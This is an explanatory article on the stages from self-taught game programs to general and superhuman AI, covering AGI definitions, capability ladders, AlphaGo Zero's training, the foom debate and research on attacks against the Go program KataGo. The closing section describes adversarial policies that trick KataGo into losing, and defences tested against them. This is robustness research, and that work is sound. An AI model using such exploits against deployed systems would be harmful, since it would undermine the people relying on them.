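# From self-teaching programs to superhuman general AI: the stages and the arguments about each

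## What are the stages, and what does each one claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people use their minds for, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. Many accounts of where the field is heading describe a sequence of stages. First, programs teach themselves to beat human experts at one task. AI then becomes general, meaning that one system can do most of the mental work people do. In the later stages, AI takes over the research that improves AI, and general AI surpasses humans at nearly everything. The mathematician I. J. Good sketched these later stages in 1965. Several of the largest AI companies now say that reaching general AI is one of their goals.

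The sequence contains four claims, each with its own evidence, though people often tell it as one story. A person can accept any one of the claims and doubt the next. For example, a program that no human can beat at Go may be unable to follow a recipe, and an AI that matches a typical office worker may still be unable to contribute to AI research.

### Terms from machine learning

Most of the systems in these accounts are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. To train the network, a computer repeatedly runs it on an example or a task, scores the output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward the system earns by acting, for example by winning a game, so nobody has to supply the correct move at each step.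 A language model is a neural network whose basic training task is to predict the next word of a text. Companies then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and work through problems.

Training takes enormous amounts of computation, and researchers track its supply as effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. The two are multiplied because an algorithm that needs a third of the computation has the same effect as tripling the hardware. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase per year. They consider this conservative, though errors in the three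 factors compound.

### The four transitions

The claim about single domains is that a program can pass the best human experts at one task by learning from experience it generates itself, without examples of human performance. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, did this. Beating the best people is easy to establish in a game and harder elsewhere. Many other famous systems also beat people, but they didn't rely only on experience they generated themselves. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world chess champion in 1997, used chess knowledge that people had written into it, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from shapes that laboratories had already worked out.

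The claim about generality is that one system, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do most cognitive tasks at about the level of a typical person, including learning tasks that are new to it. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can work almost anywhere human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Many definitions have followed, and the level of ability they require varies widely. Genewein and colleagues require the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in a 2025 definition reported in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter requires systems that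 act largely on their own and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value.

There is no accepted test for AGI, but a proposal from Burnell and colleagues shows what one could look like. They divide human cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). Testers would give the AI tasks for each faculty, kept private so that the answers could not have been in its training data. They would give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The results would show where the system falls within the human range for each faculty. A system above the human median on all ten would match at least half the sample in every faculty, but one that fell below the median on even one would probably struggle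 with some real work. Nobody can run the whole test yet, because good tasks are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

Some critics doubt that any score of this kind settles the matter. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026), in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that the older definitions centred on robustness and on transfer to unfamiliar situations, and that success on individual, often well-known tasks is poor evidence of either. The AI researcher François Chollet made a related point in 2019. He argued that benchmarks measure skill, which a system can gain from enough training data without any general capacity to reason. This objection is strongest against fixed, public tests and much weaker against private tasks or tests to which examiners keep adding new problems, since a system that keeps passing those is doing roughly what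 the critics mean by generality.

The claim about AI research is that AI can do the work of improving AI, so that progress no longer depends on the supply of human researchers. *RSI Joins the AI Roadmap to 'Super Intelligence'* (Parekh, 2026) describes a progression from humans doing the research with AI's help, to AI doing most of it under human supervision, to AI designing, training and testing its successor without human involvement. A strict standard for this stage would require the last of these, or what the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls a Superhuman AI Researcher, which fully automates AI research and development and leaves human researchers with nothing to add. Meeting that standard would not by itself produce an intelligence explosion, in which each round of improvement comes faster than the one before. That also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

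The claim about superintelligence is that general AI will far exceed humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. Superhuman skill in one field does not qualify, however large the margin. The threshold depends on which humans the AI is compared with, and Genewein and colleagues set a high one. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would do so perhaps ten times faster. They limit these hypothetical experts to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, which would keep raising the human level. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and giving it the task.

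### Why the order is not fixed

Language models have already departed from the usual order, because their breadth came before their depth. Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models were general and barely articulate. They got their breadth from predicting words in a vast amount of human writing, a task that rewards knowledge of nearly everything people write about, rather than from teaching themselves or first beating experts at something. Their depth has been catching up at very different speeds in different subjects.

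AI also began to contribute to AI research before most researchers would call it general. Parekh relays figures for August 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work and collaborated on more than 90% of it, and none of the measured work ran fully autonomously. Anthropic was measuring its own staff and product, but by its figures Claude does a substantial share of the work while people still argue over whether it is an AGI.

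The definitions allow the stages to come in different orders. If AGI means the level of the median person, an AGI need not be any good at AI research, because the median person is not. A system that is excellent at writing code and choosing experiments could also pass the research stage while being poor at much else. Superintelligence does not strictly require AI to take over AI research either. Of the four routes from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe, only recursive improvement depends on AI improving AI. The others are more scale, new kinds of AI, and large collectives of cooperating AIs, and all four can run in parallel.

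The boundaries between the stages are also blurry. Today's models already exceed people on many tasks, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start. Even a system that only equalled a good specialist in every field would have a range that no person has ever had. They regard such a system as arguably a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their two definitions.

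### The published ladders

Several groups have turned the sequence into a scale with named levels. The oldest and least precise scale runs from narrow AI through general AI to superintelligence. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* adds intermediate grades of general-purpose AI. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) built a grid for Google DeepMind with separate axes for performance and generality. OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale in July 2024, and Axios reported its wording in *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024). *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out the milestones that the AI Futures Project uses for its forecasts.

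| Ladder | Rungs, lowest to highest | What separates the rungs | Where AGI and superintelligence sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, general, super (version from Keep the Future Human) | Narrow AI; human-competitive general-purpose AI; expert-competitive general-purpose AI; full AGI; superintelligence | Breadth, then level | Full AGI is at or above top experts on essentially all cognitive tasks; superintelligence outperforms humanity's collective expertise |
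| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | No AI; Emerging; Competent; Expert; Exceptional; Superhuman. Each has a narrow and a general version | Percentile among skilled adults: 50th for Competent, 90th for Expert, 99th for Exceptional | Competent AGI fits most older definitions of AGI; superintelligence is both general and better than every human |
| OpenAI's levels (wording from Axios) | Chatbots; Reasoners; Agents; Innovators; Organizations | Kind of work | Neither is a rung |
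| From AGI to ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | AGI; superintelligence; Universal AI, a theoretical limit | Level across a very wide range of tasks | AGI is the median human on most cognitive tasks; superintelligence exceeds large groups of experts on virtually all |
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder; Superhuman AI Researcher; Superintelligent AI Researcher; Top-Human-Expert-Dominating AI; Artificial Superintelligence | Automation of AI research, then general ability | The project mostly avoids the word AGI and uses it loosely for the whole set of milestones; superintelligence is the top rung |

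The grid from Morris and colleagues is the most useful of these for distinguishing the claims, because it can classify a system that is brilliant but narrow. They rate AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, as Exceptional Narrow AI, and the later AlphaZero as Superhuman Narrow AI. They rate the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI, the lowest general rating for an AI. A single scale would have to rank either the Go program or the chatbot higher, with no good reason to choose one over the other.

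One weakness of the grid is that it has only two settings for generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes this criticism to Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, whose *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) divides generality into levels by how many kinds of task a system has mastered. Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks belong in the test and what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too.

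A system can earn a rating for "most tasks" despite a serious gap, but the ten-faculty profile from Burnell and colleagues shows the gap. The comparison groups also differ: Morris and colleagues compare a system on each skill with adults who have that skill, such as adults fluent in English for English writing, while Burnell and colleagues use one general sample for everything. A system far above people at mathematics but below them at learning on the job, for example, could count as Competent AGI under Morris and colleagues' method and still show what Burnell and colleagues call a significant cognitive weakness.

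OpenAI's scale is the hardest to compare with the others because it grades AI by what it does for its users, with no stated measure of breadth. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noted that AGI appears nowhere on it, although OpenAI was founded to build AGI. By Goldman's account, a Level 2 AI, or Reasoner, solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools. The reported wording of the higher levels includes no such human standard. An AI that does the work of an organization might be modestly or extraordinarily capable, depending on the organization. If it did the work of a large corporation, it would approach the bar that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence.

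Money has also depended on the definition of AGI. Goldman wrote in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft excluded from Microsoft's licence any technology that OpenAI's board judged to be AGI. According to Keep the Future Human, leaked documents reportedly defined AGI for the purposes of the contract as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion.

### One system on five ladders

OpenAI released the language model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that for him personally AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither gave a definition or a test. Within two weeks Legg, who had helped popularise the term AGI, called such declarations premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities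 must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* (2026).

By the simple distinction between narrow and general AI, Astra and its predecessors are general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, has argued since at least 2023 that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. *Keep the Future Human* uses a stricter definition. It counted o3, a much earlier OpenAI model, as possibly competitive with experts in mathematics and programming, so Astra is presumably at that level or higher, but to be full AGI it would have to match top experts at essentially everything without supervision.

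Astra is at least Emerging AGI in the grid from Morris and colleagues. Judging whether it is Competent requires evidence that is only partly available. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores suggest that its abilities are uneven, though percentages on different tests are not comparable, and neither score is a percentile among skilled adults. The AGI Society found that nobody had directly tested Astra on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

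Astra could be at level 3 or level 4 on OpenAI's own scale. Parekh, writing three weeks after the release, put current AI at level 3, Agents, with the levels above it still to come. But OpenAI describes level 4 only as "AI that can aid in invention", and Astra meets that description. Days after the release, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. If level 4 instead requires AI to make the discovery itself, the internal model is the better candidate.

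Genewein and colleagues place current AI below AGI because, although it is superhuman in many respects, it is not yet general enough. The AI Futures Project's scale starts at a more advanced stage than the others, since even its first stage requires AI to be worth more to a company's coding than all of its human programmers. In the summer of 2026, shortly before Astra came out, the project was still forecasting when AI would reach that stage.

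The same model, Astra, can therefore be classed as an AGI several years after the first one, an unproven candidate for AGI, an agent, an inventor's assistant, or perhaps not yet at any stage. Very little of this disagreement is about what Astra can do, although that is also hard to establish. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, and accept that a model's measured intelligence then depends partly on the software around it.

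## How does a program teach itself to beat human experts?

A self-teaching program has no expert games to copy, and its play is random when training starts. Copying its own moves wouldn't improve it, so it needs a way to find moves slightly better than the ones it would otherwise choose. In board games it can do this by looking ahead, much as a beginner plays better after working through a few replies than by playing the first move that comes to mind. During training, AlphaGo Zero looks ahead to find a better move, then adjusts its neural network to pick that move without looking ahead.

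### The training loop in AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how AlphaGo Zero learned the game through self-play, or playing against a copy of itself.

The program has one neural network. It receives the current position, s, along with the seven positions before it, and produces two outputs. One is a list of probabilities, p, with an entry for each of the 361 points on the board and another for passing. The other is a number, v, that estimates who will win, from −1 if the player about to move is sure to lose to +1 if that player is sure to win. The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

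The program looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position once, and the search uses the resulting value to update the running average of every move along the path. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

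At every step down the tree, the search follows the move a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(s, a) + k × P(s, a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a, from the viewpoint of the player choosing. P(s, a) is the probability the network gave that move, known as its prior. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, and "total visits" is the sum of these counts over all moves available in s. The constant k sets how much the search explores. The second half of the formula is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. The bonus shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the search relies mainly on the priors early on and on the averages later.

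After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into a list of probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a training game, each move's probability in π is its share of the visits, and the program picks a move at random using those probabilities, which keeps the games varied. After that it always plays the most visited move. The designers also mixed random noise into the priors at the current position so that the search could occasionally try moves to which the network had given low probabilities.

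The program plays both sides until the game ends. The computer then stores every position together with its π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared gap between the actual result and the network's estimate. The second, summed over all moves a, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those from the search. The third is the sum of the squared weights times a small constant, c. It discourages large weights, which helps stop the network from memorising its training games.

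Every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. The best network then generated the next batch of 25,000 games.

### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let k be 1. A move with no visits has a Q of 0. Suppose every simulation through A returns −0.2 and every one through B returns +0.4, although in a real search these values would change as the tree grew. Before the first simulation, all three scores are zero, so suppose the tie goes to A, which has the highest prior.

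| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 | B |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.17 | B |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.20 | B |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.22 | B |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.24 | A |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.26 | B |

B's score in simulation 3, for instance, is 0.4 + 0.3 × √2 / (1 + 1), or 0.61. By simulation 7, A's bonus has grown enough for the search to check A again, with no better result. The search first visits C in simulation 24, which is still early in a search of 1,600 simulations.

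After eight simulations A has two visits, B has six and C has none, so the training target π is 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The search visited B three times as often as A, although the network had given A twice the probability of B. If the network's estimate for the position was v = 0.1 and the program won, the first term of the loss is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. The second term is 1.03, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched π. Training therefore raises both the probability of B and the estimate for the position. Each training step is small and averages over 2,048 positions drawn from the latest 500,000 games.

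### Why each round improves on the last

The next time a similar position comes up, move B has a higher prior, so the search needs fewer simulations to find it and can use the rest to examine the opponent's replies. With the same 1,600 simulations, the search now looks further along the promising lines and finds better moves, which become the targets for the next round.

The estimates of who will win also improve. They keep the loop tied to the real game because they are learned from the result z, which the rules of Go determine regardless of what the network predicted. Positions near the end of a game are the easiest to learn because little can still change, and accurate estimates there help the search judge the positions that lead to them.

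At the end of training, search was still finding better moves than the network chose alone. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the fully trained network scored 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move.

A program that plays only against itself may not improve steadily. It can settle on a strategy that works only against itself, or lose the ability to beat its earlier versions. Previous research had suggested that such problems would arise, but Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. By the end of three days, it had rediscovered many standard corner sequences of professional play, and it came to prefer some variations that were previously unknown. It learned surprisingly late about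 ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human players learn about in their first lessons.

The same team also trained an identical network to imitate human players. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network (54.3% against 49.0%) and played better at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. The imitator never went on to play against itself, so the comparison shows the limits of imitation alone, not whether human games would have helped or hurt as a starting point for self-play.

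### From TD-Gammon to MuZero

Self-play had already produced an expert program in the early 1990s. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program whose network estimated only who would win. After each roll of the dice, the program scored every position it could move to and chose the best. Training adjusted the network's weights to bring each estimate closer to the one made a move later, and the last estimate closer to the game's actual result. According to Tech Monitor, the program ran on a single IBM workstation that could play about 300,000 games a month.

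With only the raw board as input, TD-Gammon reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, about equal to an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. The versions that challenged champions also learned without human games, but Tesauro gave them extra hand-designed inputs for human concepts such as the strength of a blockade. After TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different opening move, leading players abandoned one that had been standard for 30 years.

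Tesauro thought the dice partly explained why self-play worked in backgammon. They led the program into varied positions and helped ensure that even random games ended. In games without chance, such as checkers and Go, self-playing programs had sometimes explored a narrow set of positions and learned bad strategies that worked only in those positions. In AlphaGo Zero, noise and random move choices help vary the positions, as dice do in backgammon.

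One network in early versions of AlphaGo learned first from human experts' moves and then from self-play. In October 2015, the program beat Fan Hui, the European champion. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. It used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept some handcrafted inputs.

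After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours it won their match 100–0, using 4 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs, chips designed for neural networks) against its opponent's 48. A larger version, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. This second match is the closest to a test of whether starting from human games helps, but Master differed in other ways too, so the match doesn't isolate that effect. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took the speed of these gains as evidence about AI in general, which is a separate argument.

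Silver, Hubert and colleagues then removed several Go-specific parts in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Their program, AlphaZero, allows for draws, does not use the board's symmetry, and updates a single network continually instead of testing each new version against the best so far. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with the same settings, apart from the amount of noise. But each game had its own network, and a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

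AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours, but only because 5,000 TPU chips were generating games at once. A single chip would have needed about five years. AlphaZero played 44 million games in training, which would take a person playing ten a day about 12,000 years.

In its first chess match, AlphaZero played the champion program Stockfish, winning 28 games and drawing 72. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, people criticised the playing conditions, and AlphaZero may have had a hardware advantage. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) responded in *AlphaZero* with a match of 1,000 games at three hours each plus 15 seconds a move, running Stockfish on the kind of hardware used for its own championship. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won from common human openings and against a newer version of Stockfish. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth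 as many as Stockfish, so its advantage came from choosing which positions to examine.

MuZero went further by learning its own substitute for the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it replaced the simulator inside the search with three functions learned from play. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. The second takes that list and a possible move, and predicts the next list and any points scored. The third produces the move probabilities and the estimate of the outcome. Training requires these predictions to be accurate for several moves ahead, but doesn't require the numbers to resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go. It also set a record across 57 Atari video games, which it learned without self-play because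 they had no opponent whose role a copy of the program could take.

The Atari experiments also tested how search affected learning. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero improved faster when it ran more simulations per move during training. When the researchers replaced the search-based training with a standard method that used no search, the program learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

The table gives the main figures that Tesauro, the AlphaGo and AlphaZero teams, and Schrittwieser and colleagues reported. TD-Gammon's total of 1.5 million games comes from MIT's *TD-Gammon*.

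| Program | Games against itself | Training time and hardware | Match results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | 200,000 with raw board input; 1.5 million in total for a later version | One workstation | Version 2.1 lost by one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days; 64 graphics processors to train the network | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
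| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours; 5,000 TPUs to play, 64 to train | Stockfish: 28 wins, 72 draws (2017); 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws (2018) |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours; same hardware | Champion program Elmo: 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses (2017); won 91.2% (2018) |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million in the 2017 run | 34 hours (2017), same hardware; 13 days (2018) | AlphaGo Zero: 60–40 (2017); won 61% (2018) |
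| MuZero | Not stated; 1 million training steps per game | 12 hours for Atari | Matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go |

### Computing power and playing strength

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength depends on computing power. The experiments used Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex can be played on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the game as well as the amount of training. About 200 AlphaZero-style networks, trained on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, played hundreds of millions of games against one another. The strongest matched a program that plays Hex perfectly on those boards.

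Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points in the range between random and perfect play. A player trained with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of their games. Jones notes that a simple model gives the same odds. If two players draw random numbers and one draws twice as many as the other, that player will have the largest number two-thirds of the time. Training may similarly amount to collecting strategies, with the larger collection more likely to contain the best one, though Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

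Strength rose smoothly, without the sudden jump that learning a key idea might have produced. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones, and the computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. If that rate continued, perfect play on a 19×19 board would take about 280 million times as much computation as on a 9×9 board. Beating the best humans takes far less than perfect play, so self-play can succeed even on boards where perfect play is out of reach.

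Computation during training and computation during a game can also substitute for each other. On the 9×9 board, a player given ten times more training could search about one-fifteenth as much and remain equally strong. These results come from one game with very simple rules, and Jones cautioned that other games might behave differently. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros reported a similar relation between computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. In these games, each equal gain in Elo requires multiplying the total computation by the same factor, so steady improvement requires rapidly growing amounts of computation.

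### What people still supplied

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, which is different from learning without human input. Its designers gave it no examples of good play and no advice on strategy, but they did supply several things that the method cannot do without:

- The rules, in the form of a perfect simulator. AlphaGo Zero used them to work out the position after each imagined move, to list the legal moves and to score finished games. MuZero learned to predict the course of play inside its search, but it still needed a real game to practise in, and the game still told it which moves were legal in the current position.
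- A clear win signal. The designers chose a scoring system that gives a definite result for any final position, because the usual human systems can be ambiguous if play stops too early. This makes Go a verifiable task, one whose answers a computer can check cheaply and reliably. Similar training loops for language models depend on such checks too.
- The network and the search. The type of network came from image recognition, and the designers matched its input to the grid of the board. They told AlphaGo Zero that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. They also set up an automatic procedure to tune the search, using a network from a preliminary run.
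- The computing power to generate millions of games, and the choice of which game to learn.

People can reasonably disagree about how much this list takes away from the achievement. The rules of Go are short and contain almost nothing about how to play well, so the program did learn its strategy from self-play. But the rules also let a computer play unlimited practice games without risk and correctly determine the result of each one, which few activities outside games allow. Tesauro made this point about TD-Gammon in 1995, noting that a program learning to trade in a financial market might have only a fixed amount of past data to learn from.

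## What do self-taught game programs show about AI in general?

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, wrote that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of a debate he and the economist Robin Hanson had begun in 2008, and Hanson replied soon afterwards. The debate was about whether a single AI system could improve so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world, an outcome they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought this was likely, while Hanson expected many companies and systems to improve together, each depending on the others' work.

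### The 2017 exchange

The two disagreed about where ability comes from. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson thought that capable AI would need a lot of accumulated knowledge about each field, along with specialised parts from many companies, and that a system's basic design, or architecture, would matter less. Yudkowsky replied that Go players had built up their opening sequences and tactics over centuries, and that AlphaGo Zero used none of this and played better than its predecessors. One lab had achieved this with a fairly simple design. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. No program had redesigned itself along the way, so he concluded that very fast gains don't require self-improvement.

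Hanson accepted the achievement but thought it had little bearing on the debate. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or finding trends in data, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part. To judge how complex a strong and broad system must be, he would look at the human brain, which is arguably the only example available and seemed complex to him.

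| Argument | Premise | What AlphaGo Zero adds |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A simple program can ignore what humans know about a field and still beat programs that use it | Direct support, in Go |
| Yudkowsky | One lab can pull far ahead without parts from many other companies | Some support, though DeepMind used Google's chips and a published type of network |
| Yudkowsky | What is true of Go is also true of broad ability | Almost nothing |
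| Hanson | Simple tools can be superhuman at single tasks | Direct support |
| Hanson | Broad ability takes complex combinations of many tools | Almost nothing |

The result is therefore modest evidence for Yudkowsky. A program that could do without human knowledge of Go was more likely on his view, but Hanson's view had always allowed for narrow tools that improve quickly. If each new tool counts as evidence for Yudkowsky, the years in which nobody finds one should count as evidence against him.

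Language models later provided evidence about broad systems. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, compares the debate's predictions with what happened. It counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for Yudkowsky's view of how much AI needs human knowledge. But GPT-4 learned from a large share of all human writing, and DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II needed human games to start learning. The essay concludes that neither man could claim to have won on this question.

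It clearly favors Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky had expected better algorithms to matter much more than hardware, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. AlphaGo Zero fits Hanson's view here, since it used computing power to generate millions of games in place of human ones.

### Was AlphaGo a jump?

Yudkowsky's point about speed depends on how far Go programs departed from their earlier rate of progress. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to measure this in discussions with Yudkowsky in 2021.

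According to Christiano, Go programs improved by about one "stone" a year from 1980 to 2015, a stone being a unit of skill worth roughly 230 Elo points. The best programs of 2012 played like strong amateurs, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones better, close to what the trend predicted. Progress then sped up. Christiano put the self-taught program about 3,200 Elo above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 Elo a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took five, which put the program 11 years ahead of the trend. Some of the lead came from using more hardware during games, and ratings based on self-play tend to exaggerate differences. After allowing for both, his best guess was still a lead of about ten years.

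Christiano therefore agreed that there had been a jump, but attributed it to investment. Few people had worked on Go programs before DeepMind brought in a large team and far more computing power, and neglected problems often have easy gains left. He expected general AI to be different. He estimated that the world was already spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and thought the total could reach trillions. With so many people looking for improvements, one team would be much less likely to find ten years' worth at once.

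Yudkowsky suspected that people could always find a measure that makes past progress look smooth. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky also argued that AlphaGo added little new technology to earlier AI yet broke the trend in playing strength. Heavy investment in a field doesn't rule out another small change with a large effect. Christiano accepted part of this, saying that if AI's ability to improve AI rose the way Go ability had, it would happen extremely fast.

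Forecasts from that time were mixed. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, only one year too early. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that it might take about a decade at the recent rate of progress. Just before the match against Lee Sedol, two public forecasting sites gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning, but by then its victory over Fan Hui was public knowledge.

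Christiano's explanation fits the history of Go programs well, but it predicts smooth progress toward general AI only while many people are working on it and no part of the field is neglected.

### The attacks on KataGo

Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that self-play gave these programs a better grasp of Go than people have. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested how close real programs come to this by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero.

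The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary used KataGo's own network to predict its replies and learned only from its own side of each game, so it learned to beat KataGo without becoming good at Go. One early version got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too soon and lose on the formal scoring rules. After the researchers blocked that trick, a new adversary, trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo, found a more serious weakness. This adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

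The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Yet human amateurs beat the adversary easily. A Go expert on the team learned the method from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Others have used the method against several other leading Go programs.

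KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon lost almost every game, but a retrained one won again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they trained a new program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives the results, including one figure from the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*.

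| Defence | Attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022) | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Ring positions in practice (May 2023) | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
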